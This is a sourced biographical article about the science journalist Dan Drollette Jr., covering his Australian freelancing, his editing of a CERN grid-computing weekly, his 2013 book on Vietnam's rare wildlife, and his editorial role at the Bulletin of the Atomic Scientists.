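# Dan Drollette Jr.: From Science Reporter to Editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

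## Training, reporting and the CERN weekly

Dan Drollette Jr. is an American science journalist and an editor at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Earlier, he reported from Australia as a freelancer and worked at CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva, where he edited an online weekly about scientific computing. He has written one book, *Gold Rush in the Jungle* (2013), about the rare animals of Vietnam.

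The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is a nonprofit publisher. Scientists started it as a mimeographed newsletter in 1945, after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They wanted fellow scientists to help shape policy and the public to understand what the bombs meant for humanity. The newsletter became a magazine and later a mainly online publication. Its subjects also widened, and it now lists nuclear risk, climate change and disruptive technologies as its main areas. Many people know it only for the Doomsday Clock, whose hands show how close to catastrophe the Bulletin judges the world to be. The website is free to read. The paid magazine comes out every two months, according to The Good Beginning's charity listing, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

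### Missouri, New York and Australia

Most of the public information about Drollette's training comes from short biographical notes that he probably supplied himself. The fullest is *Dan Drollette Jr*, his entry in the member directory of the American Society of Journalists and Authors, where the form's instruction "Enter your professional bio here" still precedes the text. *Dan Drollette, Jr*, a page from his literary agency, Carnicelli Literary Management, has nearly the same sentences in nearly the same order, so the two count as a single source where they agree.

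According to both pages, Drollette earned a bachelor's degree in journalism from the University of Missouri and a master's degree from New York University, where he studied science writing in the Science, Health and Environmental Reporting Program. Neither page includes the years of the degrees.

An older source covers the master's degree. In 1997 *ScienceWriters*, the magazine of the National Association of Science Writers, published Drollette's essay on how to win a travel grant, *How One Writer Found His Passage to Eden*. In it he describes himself as a master's student in the New York University program, short of money and looking for a way to work abroad. According to a note at the end, he received a Nate Haseltine scholarship from the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing in 1993. The scholarship probably went toward his master's, which would place him at New York University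 around that year. The essay is still his own account, but he wrote it within a few years of the events and for an audience of colleagues.

The Missouri degree has no comparable support. The essay mentions only that he worked at Yellowstone National Park as a college student and that he quoted from old journalism textbooks when arguing about press freedom in Australian pubs. These details are consistent with a journalism degree but don't prove that he has one.

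The grant was a Fulbright, from the program the United States set up after the Second World War to promote peace through exchanges of citizens. Drollette's was a Postgraduate Traveling Fellowship, the kind most in demand, which covered costs from round-trip airfare to health insurance. By his account, he got the idea for the application while working part-time as a photo editor at an advertising studio on the Bowery in New York. An underwater photographer from *National Geographic* dropped in and showed slides of Lord Howe Island, an Australian national park about 400 miles out in the South Pacific. Its 293 residents protected the native birds and marine life and paid for wildlife restoration out of their palm nut harvest. Drollette read about the island in the Australian consulate's library, then proposed to visit a list of Australian parks and see what America could learn from how Australians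 ran them.

He doesn't give the year of the fellowship. Two years passed between the idea and his arrival on Lord Howe, and by the time he wrote the essay the grant had expired and he had asked for a visa extension to cover more stories. The essay also calls Boutros Boutros-Ghali a former Secretary General of the United Nations. He left that post at the end of 1996, which fits the 1997 date. Together with the 1993 scholarship, this suggests that the fellowship began between 1994 and 1996. ASJA says Drollette lived in Australia for "a total of four years". The essay covers only the first part of that time, and the notes are the only source for the rest.

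### Freelance work

*Dan Drollette Jr*, an undated author note on the bookseller AbeBooks' site, calls Drollette's kind of journalism "adventure science", meaning that he goes into the field with researchers to explain their world. It compares him to George Plimpton, the American writer who joined the Detroit Lions to write about football. The note is sales copy, and its chatty tone suggests that Drollette helped write it. For example, it jokes that he would have been the first to know if the collider at CERN had made a black hole.

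The essay supports about half of the description. He did go to the places he wrote about. On Lord Howe he waited out a tropical squall in a cottage by the lagoon while a guide, Ray Shick, explained local bushcraft and how to harvest Kentia palm nuts, the seeds of the island's main export. He flew with the Royal Flying Doctor Service, learned from an Aboriginal elder how to make a boomerang, and had trouble with poisonous spiders and cassowaries, six-foot birds that attack with their claws.

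His account of Shark Bay, where wild dolphins come to meet people, is the closest the essay comes to a reported story. The park interested him because it was unlike either a traditional preserve or a zoo. A ranger told him that the staff had to use common sense and improvise. The manager of a local tourist development said, "There's a lot of money riding on the back of those fish." Drollette doesn't point out that dolphins aren't fish. He puts the two remarks side by side, which neatly shows both a conservation experiment and the commercial interest in it. However, the people he quotes in Australia are guides, rangers and business owners, and he doesn't show any scientists at work. The claim about accompanying researchers may well be true of his magazine articles, but the essay isn't evidence for it.

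He gives the subjects of those articles but not their titles or dates. They include the social life of dolphins, the search for the last Tasmanian tiger (a striped marsupial predator that most zoologists consider extinct) and the theft of fossil dinosaur tracks. He names *Science*, *Scientific American* and *Newsday* among the publications he wrote for, and says that excerpts from his Lord Howe material had appeared in publications as different as a chemistry journal and the *Boston Globe*. A longer essay on the island was still under consideration at *Australian Geographic*.

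Drollette writes openly that the arrangement paid badly. Checks from American publishers could take months to reach him, and an Australian bank could then take five weeks to clear them. The 16-hour time difference also made him easy for editors to ignore. He chose to write as he went rather than spend the year gathering material and write it up at home. The essay ends with his ticket home, which took him through Indochina and allowed four stopovers of up to a year each.

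The later notes list more outlets. ASJA adds *International Wildlife*, *Technology Review*, *Natural History*, *Cosmos*, *New Scientist* and BBC Online, and claims that he has filed stories from every continent except Antarctica. *Dan Drollette, Jr*, a page from his book's publisher, Penguin Random House, also includes *The Sciences* and ABCNewsOnline. None of these lists links an outlet to a specific article, so they show where he has published but little about what he wrote or how often.

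Penguin Random House also credits him with three awards, from the National Association of Science Writers, the Society of Environmental Journalists, and "East Meets West", a journalism conference at the University of California, Berkeley. These awards are the weakest item in his early record because the publisher's undated page says only that he won them "recently" and names neither the prizes nor the winning pieces. The Society of Environmental Journalists award, for example, could be a first prize for a series or an honorable mention for a single story. The 1993 scholarship was separate and came from the Council for the Advancement of Science Writing.

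### The weekly about grid computing

By September 2008 Drollette had become an editor of International Science Grid This Week (iSGTW). The weekly existed because of a computing problem at CERN. Experiments on the laboratory's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring in which beams of protons collide, would produce more data than the computers at any one site could process. The solution was grid computing, which links computers at many sites. Grid software splits a large calculation into pieces, sends each piece to a machine with free capacity, and collects the results.

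According to Lab Online's *Computer grid advocate celebrates a year of networking* (2007), a grid could do in minutes what might take an average PC many months. The article described grids that use the idle time of ordinary computers. The LHC's grid mainly connected whole computing centres, but it shared out work on the same principle. CERN's council approved the LHC grid in September 2001, and a plan of action followed by March 2002, according to Symmetry's *Happy 10th Birthday, WLCG!* (2011), which republished an iSGTW story. Ian Bird, who ran the grid at CERN, told the weekly that the biggest achievement was how well it worked so early in the collider's life.

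The weekly began in the United States, where Open Science Grid, the main grid for American scientists on two of the LHC's experiments, started a newsletter about research that depended on grids. A November issue of Science Grid This Week (2005) has a calendar of conferences, from Cyprus to Seattle, and an image of the week with a caption about a particle detector in California that weighs more than a thousand tons. A European project, Enabling Grids for E-sciencE, joined a year later, and the international version began appearing in November 2006.

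The US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation funded the weekly. The European Commission also contributed through several grid projects, including GridTalk, whose sole purpose was to publicise grid computing.

Readers got the weekly free by email. In 2007 CERN's computing newsletter reported that it had more than 3,000 subscribers and had published its 30th issue in August. Thirty issues in about nine months means that it skipped some weeks. Those numbers probably predate Drollette. In a funding proposal from around November 2009, during his period, GridTalk called the publication "growing" and said that it would serve existing and potential users of grids and high-performance computers. The proposal had other products for policy makers and the general public, so Drollette's readers were mostly people who already worked with large computers or might soon need to.

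iSGTW's *Beam Day* (2008), an editorial marking the LHC's first circulating beam on 10 September, lists the publication's editors in order: Katie Yurkewicz, Danielle Venton, Cristy Burne (who had moved to GridTalk), and then Drollette and Anne Heavey as European and American co-editors. The text comes from a copy posted on an unrelated blog three days later. iSGTW let anyone reprint its articles with credit, and nothing in the copy looks altered.

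The weekly belonged to a transatlantic partnership, although ASJA calls it "CERN's on-line weekly magazine" and says Drollette edited it for three years. CERN coordinated the European project behind the weekly, and the biographical notes place his office there, 100 yards from the point where beams enter the LHC. At least in 2008, he shared the editing with a colleague in the United States.

The three years are harder to check. Venton (2007), in *iSGTW*, spoke at an American grid meeting that March as editor-in-chief, and Burne held the post after her, so Drollette started after March 2007 and no later than September 2008. Two weeks after the editorial, a Daniel Drollette, surely the same man, gave a ten-minute talk at a European grid conference in Istanbul. The programme entry for Drollette (2008), in *Short talk*, lists no affiliation, but the session was about how scientists could interest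 journalists in their successes. The last dated record is from 15 September 2010, when Drollette and Lalloo (2010), in *eScienceTalk/iSGTW*, presented the weekly and the project that had taken over from GridTalk. The dated records therefore cover two years. If the three years in the notes are correct and were continuous, he began between September 2007 and September 2008 and left between September 2010 and September 2011.

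The editorial promised a balance of grid research from around the world, on subjects from physics, chemistry and biology to storm prediction and ancient literature. An editor had to find such stories among research groups that were not used to publicity and make them readable for people in other fields. CCL's *BXGrid Featured in ISGTW* announced a 2009 feature about a grid for research on biometrics, the identification of people by their physical traits. For the start of the LHC, the editors added a special section to the page for several weeks, with links to their earlier coverage. That autumn, dozens of journalists from elsewhere toured CERN to learn about the grid. *A grid for all sciences* (earleholland, 2008) introduced the trip of one of them, an Ohio State science writer.

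iSGTW reported on behalf of the grid projects it covered, which helped to pay for it and wanted their successes known. The organisers of the 2010 session were open about this, and promised that the iSGTW editor would talk about being a "tame" journalist. Drollette had less room there to write that an experiment had failed than a freelancer selling a story to *Science* or *Newsday*, but he gained several years' practice in getting specialists to explain their work to outsiders.

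## Gold Rush in the Jungle, the 2013 book

Drollette first reported from Vietnam about ten years before he joined CERN, and the resulting book came out after he had left. Crown, a division of Random House, published *Gold Rush in the Jungle* on 16 April 2013, priced at $25. The trade magazine Kirkus Reviews called it his debut in its review, *Gold Rush in the Jungle*. Drollette also told Malandrinos it was his first book in *An Interview with Dan Drolette Jr*, conducted for a writers' conference later that year.

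Drollette doesn't seem to have published another book. In the interview, he was planning one on CERN's search for the Higgs boson that would focus on the laboratory's "oddball people and situations", but there is no sign that it came out. LibreReads' reader listing for *Gold Rush in the Jungle* has nothing under its heading for his other books, although this is weak evidence because a list can easily be lost when a page is copied.

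Drollette also says in the interview that he started at CERN when the laboratory switched on the collider and left the week it announced the Higgs boson. That would mean he worked there from September 2008 to July 2012, nearly four years, although his biographical notes list three.

### New species and the trade in them

Drollette writes about a series of zoological discoveries that began in the early 1990s, mostly in the mountains where Vietnam meets Laos and Cambodia. The most striking was the saola, a horned animal that looks like a cross between a goat and an ox. Bille (2019), in *Book Review*, describes it as easily the largest new mammal found in Eurasia since 1937, and so unusual that it has its own genus. Biologists also found new species of muntjac, a small deer that barks. In the prologue, which AbeBooks reproduces, Drollette writes that researchers had found an average of two new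 species of plant or animal every week for ten years.

Drollette uses "new" loosely. His short list of recent finds includes a possible missing link between domestic cattle and their wild ancestors, evidently the kouprey, a forest ox that had turned up at the Paris zoo in 1937, according to Publishers Weekly. Vietnam's Javan rhino was also a rediscovery, since zoologists knew the species but thought it had died out on the Asian mainland.

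Weeks, in *Gold Rush in the Jungle*, summarizes the argument for why these animals stayed hidden. Bad roads, long rainy seasons and tropical disease kept explorers out in colonial times. The wars of the 1950s to 1970s devastated some regions but affected others less, and diplomatic isolation then held back the economy. Drollette's main claim, as he told Malandrinos, is that peace has been more dangerous than war for Vietnam's wildlife. Loggers now cut forests to supply furniture exporters, and newly rich customers in Vietnam and abroad buy rare animals as medicine, trophies or restaurant meals.

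Rare animals are hard to protect because they sell for so much. Weeks cites the book's figure of $5,000 per kilogram for a turtle that buyers believe can cure cancer, and notes that a villager may earn several months' wages from one rare animal. Open Media Boston's *Book Review* quotes Drollette's estimate that a tiger's parts sell for $10,000 to $15,000, and sometimes as much as $30,000. Bille gives the price of a tiger as $250,000, but that is the book's price for an average rhino horn, so Bille probably confused the two. Drollette says the saola has declined from thousands of animals to about 200.

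### Tilo Nadler's rescue center

The book's main character is Tilo Nadler, who founded the Endangered Primate Rescue Center in Cuc Phuong National Park, 74 miles southwest of Hanoi. (Several reviewers wrongly call it a "Research Center".) Nadler grew up in East Germany and wanted to be a biologist, but the state reserved the subject for students from working-class families in the Communist Party. He trained as an air-conditioning engineer and studied biology in his free time.

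*Vietnam's Wildlife Repairman*, an earlier magazine profile (Drollette, 2001), describes how the center began. On a visit to Vietnam in 1991, Nadler saw a pair of Delacour's langurs, black-and-white monkeys with a wild population of perhaps 250. Two years later he took in two that the authorities had confiscated at a meat market. Few other places could have kept them alive. Langurs depend on stomach bacteria that can digest only certain leaves, seeds and unripe fruit, and ripe fruit can kill the langurs. Nadler's staff discussed the animals' dung at breakfast because it was one of the best signs of whether a new arrival was getting the right leaves.

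Nadler's own report, *Twenty years Endangered Primate Rescue Center, Vietnam* (Nadler, 2013), supports some of what Drollette wrote about the center. According to the report, the center started with eight primates in 1993 and had 153 in 2012, close to the 150 in Drollette's prologue. Confiscated animals at the center also led to the discovery of the grey-shanked douc langur in 1997, which supports Drollette's story that an unknown langur once appeared on Nadler's doorstep.

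The prologue is less reliable on the center's size. Drollette describes one five-acre semi-wild enclosure and "a small volunteer operation". By 2012 Nadler had two such enclosures totaling about 17 acres, and about 20 Vietnamese keepers whose wages helped support families in nearby villages. The first enclosure, which covered five acres, was finished in 1998, the year Drollette first visited.

The center had great success breeding primates, with 187 births across nine species by 2012, but was slower to return animals to the forest. The center released ten radio-collared lorises in 2000 and five Delacour's langurs in 2011 and 2012. Eight Hatinh langurs went to a large enclosure in another park in 2007 to prepare for release, but Nadler writes that mismanagement kept them there. About 30 percent of the confiscated primates died despite veterinary care.

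### The last rhino at Cat Tien

The story of Vietnam's Javan rhinos shows how Drollette moves from a field scene to science and then to policy. Audubon published it as *The Last Rhinoceros* on the day the book came out, according to Audubon's page of his articles.

Drollette begins with newspaper reports from 2011 that poachers had killed the last of these rhinos in Cat Tien National Park the year before. Rangers had found the body full of bullets, with the horn sawn off. He then goes back to the monsoon of 1998, when he sat in a ranger's hut in the park with Gert Polet, a Dutch adviser from the World Wildlife Fund, while leeches crawled among the teacups. Two feet of water covered parts of the main trail, and Polet worried about unexploded bombs and mines whenever he sent out a survey team.

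These details help explain how such a large animal could escape notice 94 miles from Ho Chi Minh City. Drollette was less precise when he told Malandrinos the story, saying the rhinos were "only an hour's drive" from the city.

The science starts with a rhino killed near Cat Tien in 1988. Researchers linked it genetically to the Javan rhino, which they had thought survived only in one reserve on Java. Biologists almost never saw the remaining animals, so they tried to count them by making plaster casts of footprints, examining dung and setting up automatic cameras. A 1998 study of the footprints suggested a dozen rhinos or more, but Polet suspected only five to seven. The animals were smaller than their relatives elsewhere and showed signs of a poor diet, possibly because bamboo and rattan had crowded out the shrubs and small trees they ate.

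The difference mattered because the hopeful biologists were relying on precedents. Indian rhinos had recovered from as few as 20 animals and southern white rhinos from 20 to 40. Even the higher estimate for Cat Tien was below 20.

Drollette uses the park at Cat Tien to discuss policy. The government had justified creating the park as a way to protect the rhino, and the plan joined three separate pieces of lowland forest into a reserve of 270 square miles. The zoologist George Schaller explains the reasoning to him: people will work to protect a big, beautiful animal, and because it needs a lot of space, hundreds of other species benefit. Biologists usually call such an animal an umbrella species. The approach protected the forest but not the rhino, because the park could not stop poachers drawn by the value of rhino horn.

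Another zoologist, Alan Rabinowitz, tells Drollette that someone should have caught the last animals for breeding and that leaving them in the forest was "pure stupidity". His view carries some weight because, as Bille reports, he hated zoos. But nobody in the rhino story answers him, and it isn't obvious that one or two animals could have saved the population. Drollette's 2001 profile was more balanced on captive breeding. In it, Joe Walston of the Wildlife Conservation Society compared captive breeding to life support for a body that can no longer function on its own, and argued for protecting whole landscapes. Nadler replied that environmental education takes 20 years to show results and that his langurs didn't have ten years left.

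A later scientific paper, *Lessons learned from the loss of a flagship* (Brooks, Dudley and colleagues, 2014), supports the central facts. It confirms that a poacher killed Vietnam's last Javan rhino in 2010 and attributes the species' collapse across its range to hunting. Polet, Drollette's main source at the park, co-wrote the paper, so it isn't fully independent of Drollette's account.

### How Drollette made the book

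The idea came from Colin Groves, a mammal expert at the Australian National University in Canberra. When Drollette visited his office, Groves took out an old atlas marked with the routes of the few major expeditions that had surveyed Vietnam's wildlife in the twentieth century. He also praised Nadler's work. Drollette wrote a series of magazine articles on the subject. Much later, he showed them to an instructor at the Bread Loaf Writers' Conference, who told him they had "the makings of a book".

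Drollette's first trip was almost certainly in 1998. Bille and Kirkus Reviews both give that year, and Drollette's own scene at Cat Tien is set then. Open Media Boston gives 1997, which may be a mistake. His ticket home from Australia went through Indochina, so the trip could have been a stopover on that journey.

The other dated trip was in 2010. Wolff (2013) writes in *Gold Rush in the Jungle by Dan Drollette, Jr. @ NYJB* that the book has two parts, headed by those two years. Kirkus Reviews treats the return visit as the book's core. Bille mentions "several trips", but no others are dated. Drollette writes that he was last at Cat Tien in 1998, so he must have put together the end of the rhino story from interviews and news reports.

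He also reported outside Vietnam, visiting a Swedish museum devoted to Linnaeus, the founder of modern biological classification, and covering rare plants in Hawaii. The publisher's description of *Gold Rush in the Jungle* on NetGalley lists former prisoners of war, former Viet Cong and the first postwar American ambassador among his sources. Checking facts was difficult once he was home in Massachusetts, many time zones from the people he had interviewed. His editor returned the manuscript with hundreds of suggested changes.

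Drollette drew directly on his articles for the book, as the 2001 profile of Nadler shows. The prologue opens with the same daybreak over limestone mountains, in nearly the same words, although the number of animals at the center has risen from 100 to 150. Groves's compliment that Nadler had "chalked up quite an achievement" appears in both. Another compliment is much stronger in the book. In 2001 Groves called Nadler "one of the unsung heroes of primate conservation", while in the book Nadler is "the unsung hero of Indochina wildlife protection", though Groves may have said both.

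Drollette also spoke about the making of the book at TEDxFulbright in Frankfurt, a conference for people connected with the Fulbright program. The author note on AbeBooks mentions a video of the talk but gives no date. He most likely gave it on 11 November 2012, five months before the book was published. Heidelberg University's *Newsletter 80/2012* (2012) announced a TEDxFulbright meeting that day at the German Architecture Museum, with an unnamed "Science Journalist from CERN" among the speakers.

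### Reviews

Reviewers disagreed most about whether the book holds together. Kirkus Reviews found it generally well researched and well written but "somewhat unfocused and repetitive", and thought it sometimes read like a patchwork of old feature articles. The recycled opening gives that criticism some support. The reviewer also thought the passages on Hanoi's turtles and on a botanical garden in Hawaii didn't belong.

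The turtles seem a harsh choice, since they are among the rarest animals in Vietnam. The Hawaiian material is harder to defend as relevant, but it may have produced some of the best writing. In her *Discover* review, *'Gold Rush In The Jungle' is a conservation gem*, the biologist Wilcox says Drollette's portraits of scientists made her cry on a plane. One of her examples is a botanist who thinks of rare plants as friends and wants to get drunk when one dies. Open Media Boston also singled out a biologist's failure to save a plant. The book seems to have pleased readers who wanted to meet conservationists more than those who wanted a tightly argued case about Vietnam.

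Antonio Pasolini, reviewing the book for CleanTechies, admired its atmosphere and photographic descriptions but sometimes found the amount of information overwhelming and Drollette's voice "a little loud".

The other reviews were warmer. Wolff, in the *New York Journal of Books*, called the book a page-turner and "an exemplar of pop science writing". The full text, on Wolff's site The Driftless Area Review, focuses on a political contradiction in which one-party rule can speed up the paperwork for saving a species while it cripples private communication. Publishers Weekly praised Drollette for giving both poetic and practical reasons to protect these animals. Weeks liked that he raised hard questions, such as whether to save one obscure species or try to protect many at once.

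Some of this praise came from people with a connection to Drollette. Weeks wrote in the newsletter of the Society of Environmental Journalists and sat on the society's board. Drollette was a member and had won one of its awards, and Crown's marketing plan included outreach to the society. Wilcox disclosed that she had met him over coffee at a scientific conference before she agreed to review the book. Kirkus Reviews and Publishers Weekly have no visible tie to him, so their verdicts, one mixed and one favorable, are more useful.

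Penguin Random House's page for *Gold Rush in the Jungle* quotes Wolff, Wilcox and Publishers Weekly but not Kirkus Reviews. It also includes endorsements from well-known writers, including Elizabeth Kolbert and Bill McKibben. These endorsements are weaker evidence than the full reviews because publishers usually collect them to sell a book.

Ordinary readers have been fairly positive about the book, which averages 3.82 out of 5 from 76 ratings on LibreReads. In *Vietnam*, Gray (2013), a blogger who normally writes about movies, was "ready to pack my bags" despite the leeches and landmines. Bille called the book "amazing and very important".

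## Editor at the Bulletin: titles, dates and duties

Drollette joined the Bulletin sometime between 2012 and about 2019. There seems to have been no public announcement, and it isn't clear how he got the job or what his first title was.

That range rests on two indirect clues. The first is that, by his own account, Drollette left CERN in July 2012. The second is an undated submission to Slashdot, a technology news site where readers submit links with a short pitch. In it, he promoted a multimedia package about the offshore wind farm at Block Island, Rhode Island, with the words "The Bulletin goes to the smallest town in the smallest state". He was almost certainly working for the Bulletin by then. Slashdot's submission numbers rise over time, and this one falls between his post about a UN climate report, evidently the one from October 2018, and his post about the arrival of COVID-19. His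 older posts don't mention the Bulletin.

### Deputy editor and executive editor

Drollette has had at least two titles. His agency, Carnicelli Literary Management, calls him deputy editor on an undated page. No dated page with that title has turned up, so it's unclear when he held it or for how long.

The evidence for the title of executive editor is much better. The earliest dated example is the contributor note under his November 2023 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The title appears again in January 2024 and in the Bulletin's *2024 Annual Report*. It is also in *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, December 29th, 2025* (2025), a Bulletin newsletter that Salisbury CND, a local branch of Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, reposted on its website. His ASJA directory entry still listed the title in July 2026.

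Drollette was probably deputy editor before he became executive editor. He is listed as executive editor on pages dated from late 2023 to the end of 2025, and serving as deputy between those dates would have meant a demotion and a second promotion within about two years. If he was deputy first, he became executive editor by November 2023.

John Mecklin was deputy editor until January 2014, with responsibility for biological and chemical weapons and emerging threats, according to the Bulletin's *John Mecklin to succeed Mindy Kay Bricker as Editor of the Bulletin* (2013). Nothing shows that Drollette succeeded him directly, so the vacancy doesn't establish when Drollette became deputy editor. Nor does anything show that the job kept the same duties.

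Mecklin led the Bulletin's editorial work for nearly all of Drollette's documented time there. He took over on 1 January 2014 from Bricker, who had been editor since 2010. A press release from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) describes Mecklin as editor-in-chief of both the website and the magazine, so he would have overseen Drollette's work on either. *John Mecklin*, a profile from TANDO, the think tank where he is now a fellow, gives his years in the post as 2014 to 2026.

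The journalist Sharon Weinberger replaced Mecklin as editor-in-chief in 2026. Mecklin still held the post in mid-January, and by August *What's new at the Bulletin* had a headline welcoming Weinberger.

Drollette's title since the change is uncertain. The July directory entry is the most recent page that lists him as executive editor, but it may be out of date, since members of professional societies don't always update their entries. He was still introducing the magazine in November 2026, so he evidently kept at least part of the job.

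### Editing the magazine

Each issue of the magazine usually has a theme. Most authors are outside experts, who work with the Bulletin's editors to make their articles accessible, according to the Bulletin's *2025 Annual Report*. The 2025 themes included nuclear materials, environmental tipping points, pandemics and geopolitical flashpoints. Editing that range of material requires understanding experts in fields as different as physics and epidemiology, which is close to what Drollette did at CERN.

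The magazine brought in about $280,000 in the 2025 financial year, or 8 percent of the Bulletin's $3.5 million revenue. It reaches 7,500 libraries, while the free website has more than 500,000 readers a month.

The best evidence of what Drollette edits is the editor field in the code of the Bulletin's web pages. His name is in that field on the main pages of the July and November 2026 issues and on individual articles by other people. In one of these, *Washington should pursue trilateral arms control*, from the May issue, Kroenig and Marine (2026) argue that agreements between the United States and Russia alone no longer suffice. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic nuclear weapons, has expired, and China could have 1,500 warheads by 2035.

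The field doesn't describe his duties either, since it also lists him as editor of the July introduction, which he wrote himself. It may just record who prepared each page for publication, although it would be odd for his name to appear on so many pages if he had little to do with their contents.

His signed introductions are firmer evidence. The table below includes two issues that Mecklin introduced alone, because they show that Drollette didn't introduce every issue. The table is surely incomplete, since the magazine comes out six times a year.

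| Issue | Subject | Who introduced it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The state of climate change | Drollette |
| January 2024 | What people can do to turn back the Doomsday Clock | Drollette |
| September 2024 | Protecting elections and democracy | Mecklin and Drollette |
| December 2025 | The Bulletin's 80th anniversary | Mecklin |
| January 2026 | Winners of a short fiction contest | Mecklin |
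| July 2026 | Films about doomsday | Drollette |
| November 2026 | Trump and climate science | Drollette |

Both of Mecklin's issues marked special occasions for the Bulletin. For the anniversary, Mecklin (2025) interviewed Kennette Benedict, the former executive director who had appointed him. In January he introduced the contest winners, according to Salisbury CND's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, January 15, 2026* (2026). Drollette's issues more often covered one of the Bulletin's regular subjects.

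### How the introductions work

Drollette's November 2023 essay on climate change shows how he introduces an issue. He starts with fires in Hawaii, floods in New England and extreme heat in the Southwest, all news that readers would remember. He then explains "weather whiplash", an area's quick shift from one extreme to another, and attributes it to the extra heat in the atmosphere.

The rest of the essay describes the contributors' views. The journalist Jeff Goodell wants readers to feel heat as a physical danger that can bend railroad tracks and kill people. Emily Atkin, who writes a climate newsletter, thinks most climate journalism lacks anger. Beverly Law and three colleagues argue that wildfires are inevitable, so the problem to solve is how houses catch fire. Anne van Valkengoed, an environmental psychologist, considers climate anxiety a healthy response that can motivate action, but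 still wants scientists and practitioners to find ways to reduce it. Steven Chu, a Nobel laureate in physics and former US energy secretary, is hopeful about batteries and renewable energy.

Drollette's essay begins with disasters but ends hopefully, with Chu's remark that the Stone Age didn't end because people ran out of stones.

Drollette usually makes clear whose opinion he is giving. The main exception is a sentence suggesting that reporters who settle for "regurgitating facts" may be one reason for delay and denial on climate change. It comes right after his summary of Atkin's argument and could be her view, his, or both.

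Drollette presents each contributor's position sympathetically, without arguing with it or setting the contributors against each other, although he could have done so in this issue. Atkin wants reporters to convey more emotion about the climate, while van Valkengoed wants people to suffer less anxiety about it. These aims are compatible, since anger and anxiety are different, but a reader might wonder how to pursue both. Drollette also leaves out at least one contribution, an excerpt from a book by the climate scientist Michael Mann about the extinction of the dinosaurs, which Salisbury CND's copy of the newsletter lists with the issue.

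### Doomsday at the movies

The *July 2026* (2026) issue was unusual for the Bulletin because it was about films. Its cover, by Thomas Gaulkin, combines stills from *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's satire of nuclear war, with a burnt strip of film.

Drollette (2026), in *Introduction*, published on 8 July, presents an issue of essays about films on the Bulletin's main subjects: nuclear weapons and nuclear energy, climate change, biological threats and artificial intelligence. The essays discuss how good the films are as art and whether they have drawn attention to ethical problems, made the public more aware of them and inspired people to act. According to the summary, the issue includes the best films and "maybe some of the worst".

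The second question is much harder. A critic can judge a film by watching it, but showing that it led to activism means separating its influence from everything else in the news at the time. The question also matters to the Bulletin, because the Doomsday Clock is another attempt to change public opinion with a dramatic image.

The Bulletin had been interested in the subject for years. In 2018 it published an article by Dawn Stover marking 35 years since *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, and in its 2025 annual report it noted that Hollywood directors were returning to nuclear weapons in films such as *A House of Dynamite*. Drollette had also recommended, in a Slashdot post, a nuclear security specialist's analysis of *Game of Thrones* that compared the difficulty of managing dragons to that of managing nuclear weapons.

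### Climate science under Trump

The November 2026 issue covered a more familiar subject, and Drollette titled his introduction "Trump, MAGA, DOGE, and the future of climate science". DOGE was the US government's cost-cutting team, which Elon Musk led in 2025. The introduction's summary in the Bulletin's *November 2026* (2026) is a single question about the "net effect" Trump has had on attempts to limit warming.

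The word "net" leaves open the possibility that other forces, such as cheaper renewable energy, have offset some of what the administration has done. The question is also about warming, which isn't quite the subject of the title. A government could badly damage climate research without much immediate effect on emissions, or the other way round.

One contributor, Sobel (2026), focuses mainly on the research in *Cuts, evictions, and job losses*, a first-hand account of working on atmospheric and climate science at Columbia University during Trump's second term. The article's summary attributes American science's success to postwar traditions: generous funding awarded on merit through peer review, academic freedom, openness to foreign talent, and control of the system by scientists rather than politicians. It describes all of these as now "under siege" and says it is an open question what will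 replace them.

Sobel is well placed to describe what the cuts have done to people in his field, but one researcher's experience can't establish the net effect on warming that Drollette asks about. That would take evidence on emissions, energy policy and how other countries have responded.

The Bulletin had already taken a position on part of this. Its 2025 annual report described a year of "attacks on climate science" and criticized the administration for cutting research funding and removing information from government websites. Jessica McKenzie, its climate editor, described attacks on science as the defining climate story of 2025. Drollette's question is more open than either statement, but readers who knew the Bulletin's earlier coverage were unlikely to expect the answer to favor Trump.

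### Interviews, recommendations and Slashdot

Drollette also writes for the Bulletin, most often as an interviewer. The November 2023 issue includes his interviews with Goodell, Atkin and Chu. That year he also published "Memories of Oppie", about a Manhattan Project physicist's recollections of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In 2025 the Bulletin included the article in a selection of its work arranged by decade, according to Salisbury CND's *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists December 11th 2025* (2025).

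An undated page of interviews on the website of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has ten entries. Two are by Drollette, including one about nuclear weapons. He has also written about nuclear weapons for the website's "What We're Reading" column.

Part of Drollette's job is getting people to read other writers' work. At the end of 2025 he chose a "baker's dozen" of the year's best magazine articles, and the Bulletin made them free for a few weeks so that nonsubscribers could see why he had picked them.

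He did something similar on Slashdot, apparently on his own initiative. His 15 submissions include five on nuclear weapons, one on the cybersecurity of nuclear power plants, four on climate, three on energy and two on biosecurity. Not all link to the Bulletin; one recommends a *Teen Vogue* article about a group of nuclear experts working together to manage the risk of conflict.

The pitches are livelier than his introductions. In a post for the anniversary of the Nagasaki bombing, he listed what went wrong on the flight: a typhoon was coming, the fuel pump failed, and the crew missed their rendezvous and couldn't see the primary target. Worst of all, the bomb began its countdown to detonation before the plane was halfway there. He showed the same eye for a good story in his account of the rhinos at Cat Tien.

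They are also more opinionated. Drollette wrote that the world "absolutely, positively, must tackle climate change speedily". He dismissed the idea that geoengineering, or deliberately altering the climate to counter warming, would be an easy or one-time solution. He called a new American land-based missile "expensive, unnecessary, and highly vulnerable" in a post that probably promoted Elisabeth Eaves's 2021 Bulletin article about it.

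These pitches are the closest he comes to publicly stating his own views on the Bulletin's subjects, but he wrote them to get Slashdot's readers to click on a link, and a pitch of two or three sentences often adopts the argument of the article it promotes. The urgency about climate change is probably his own, since he expresses it in his own words before quoting the authors. The verdict on the missile could be mostly Eaves's.

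### Writing about AI

AI is a small part of Drollette's work. None of the Slashdot posts is about AI, and the one AI interview on the website's interviews page is by a colleague, Lucien Crowder. The July 2026 issue included films about AI, but only as one subject among several.

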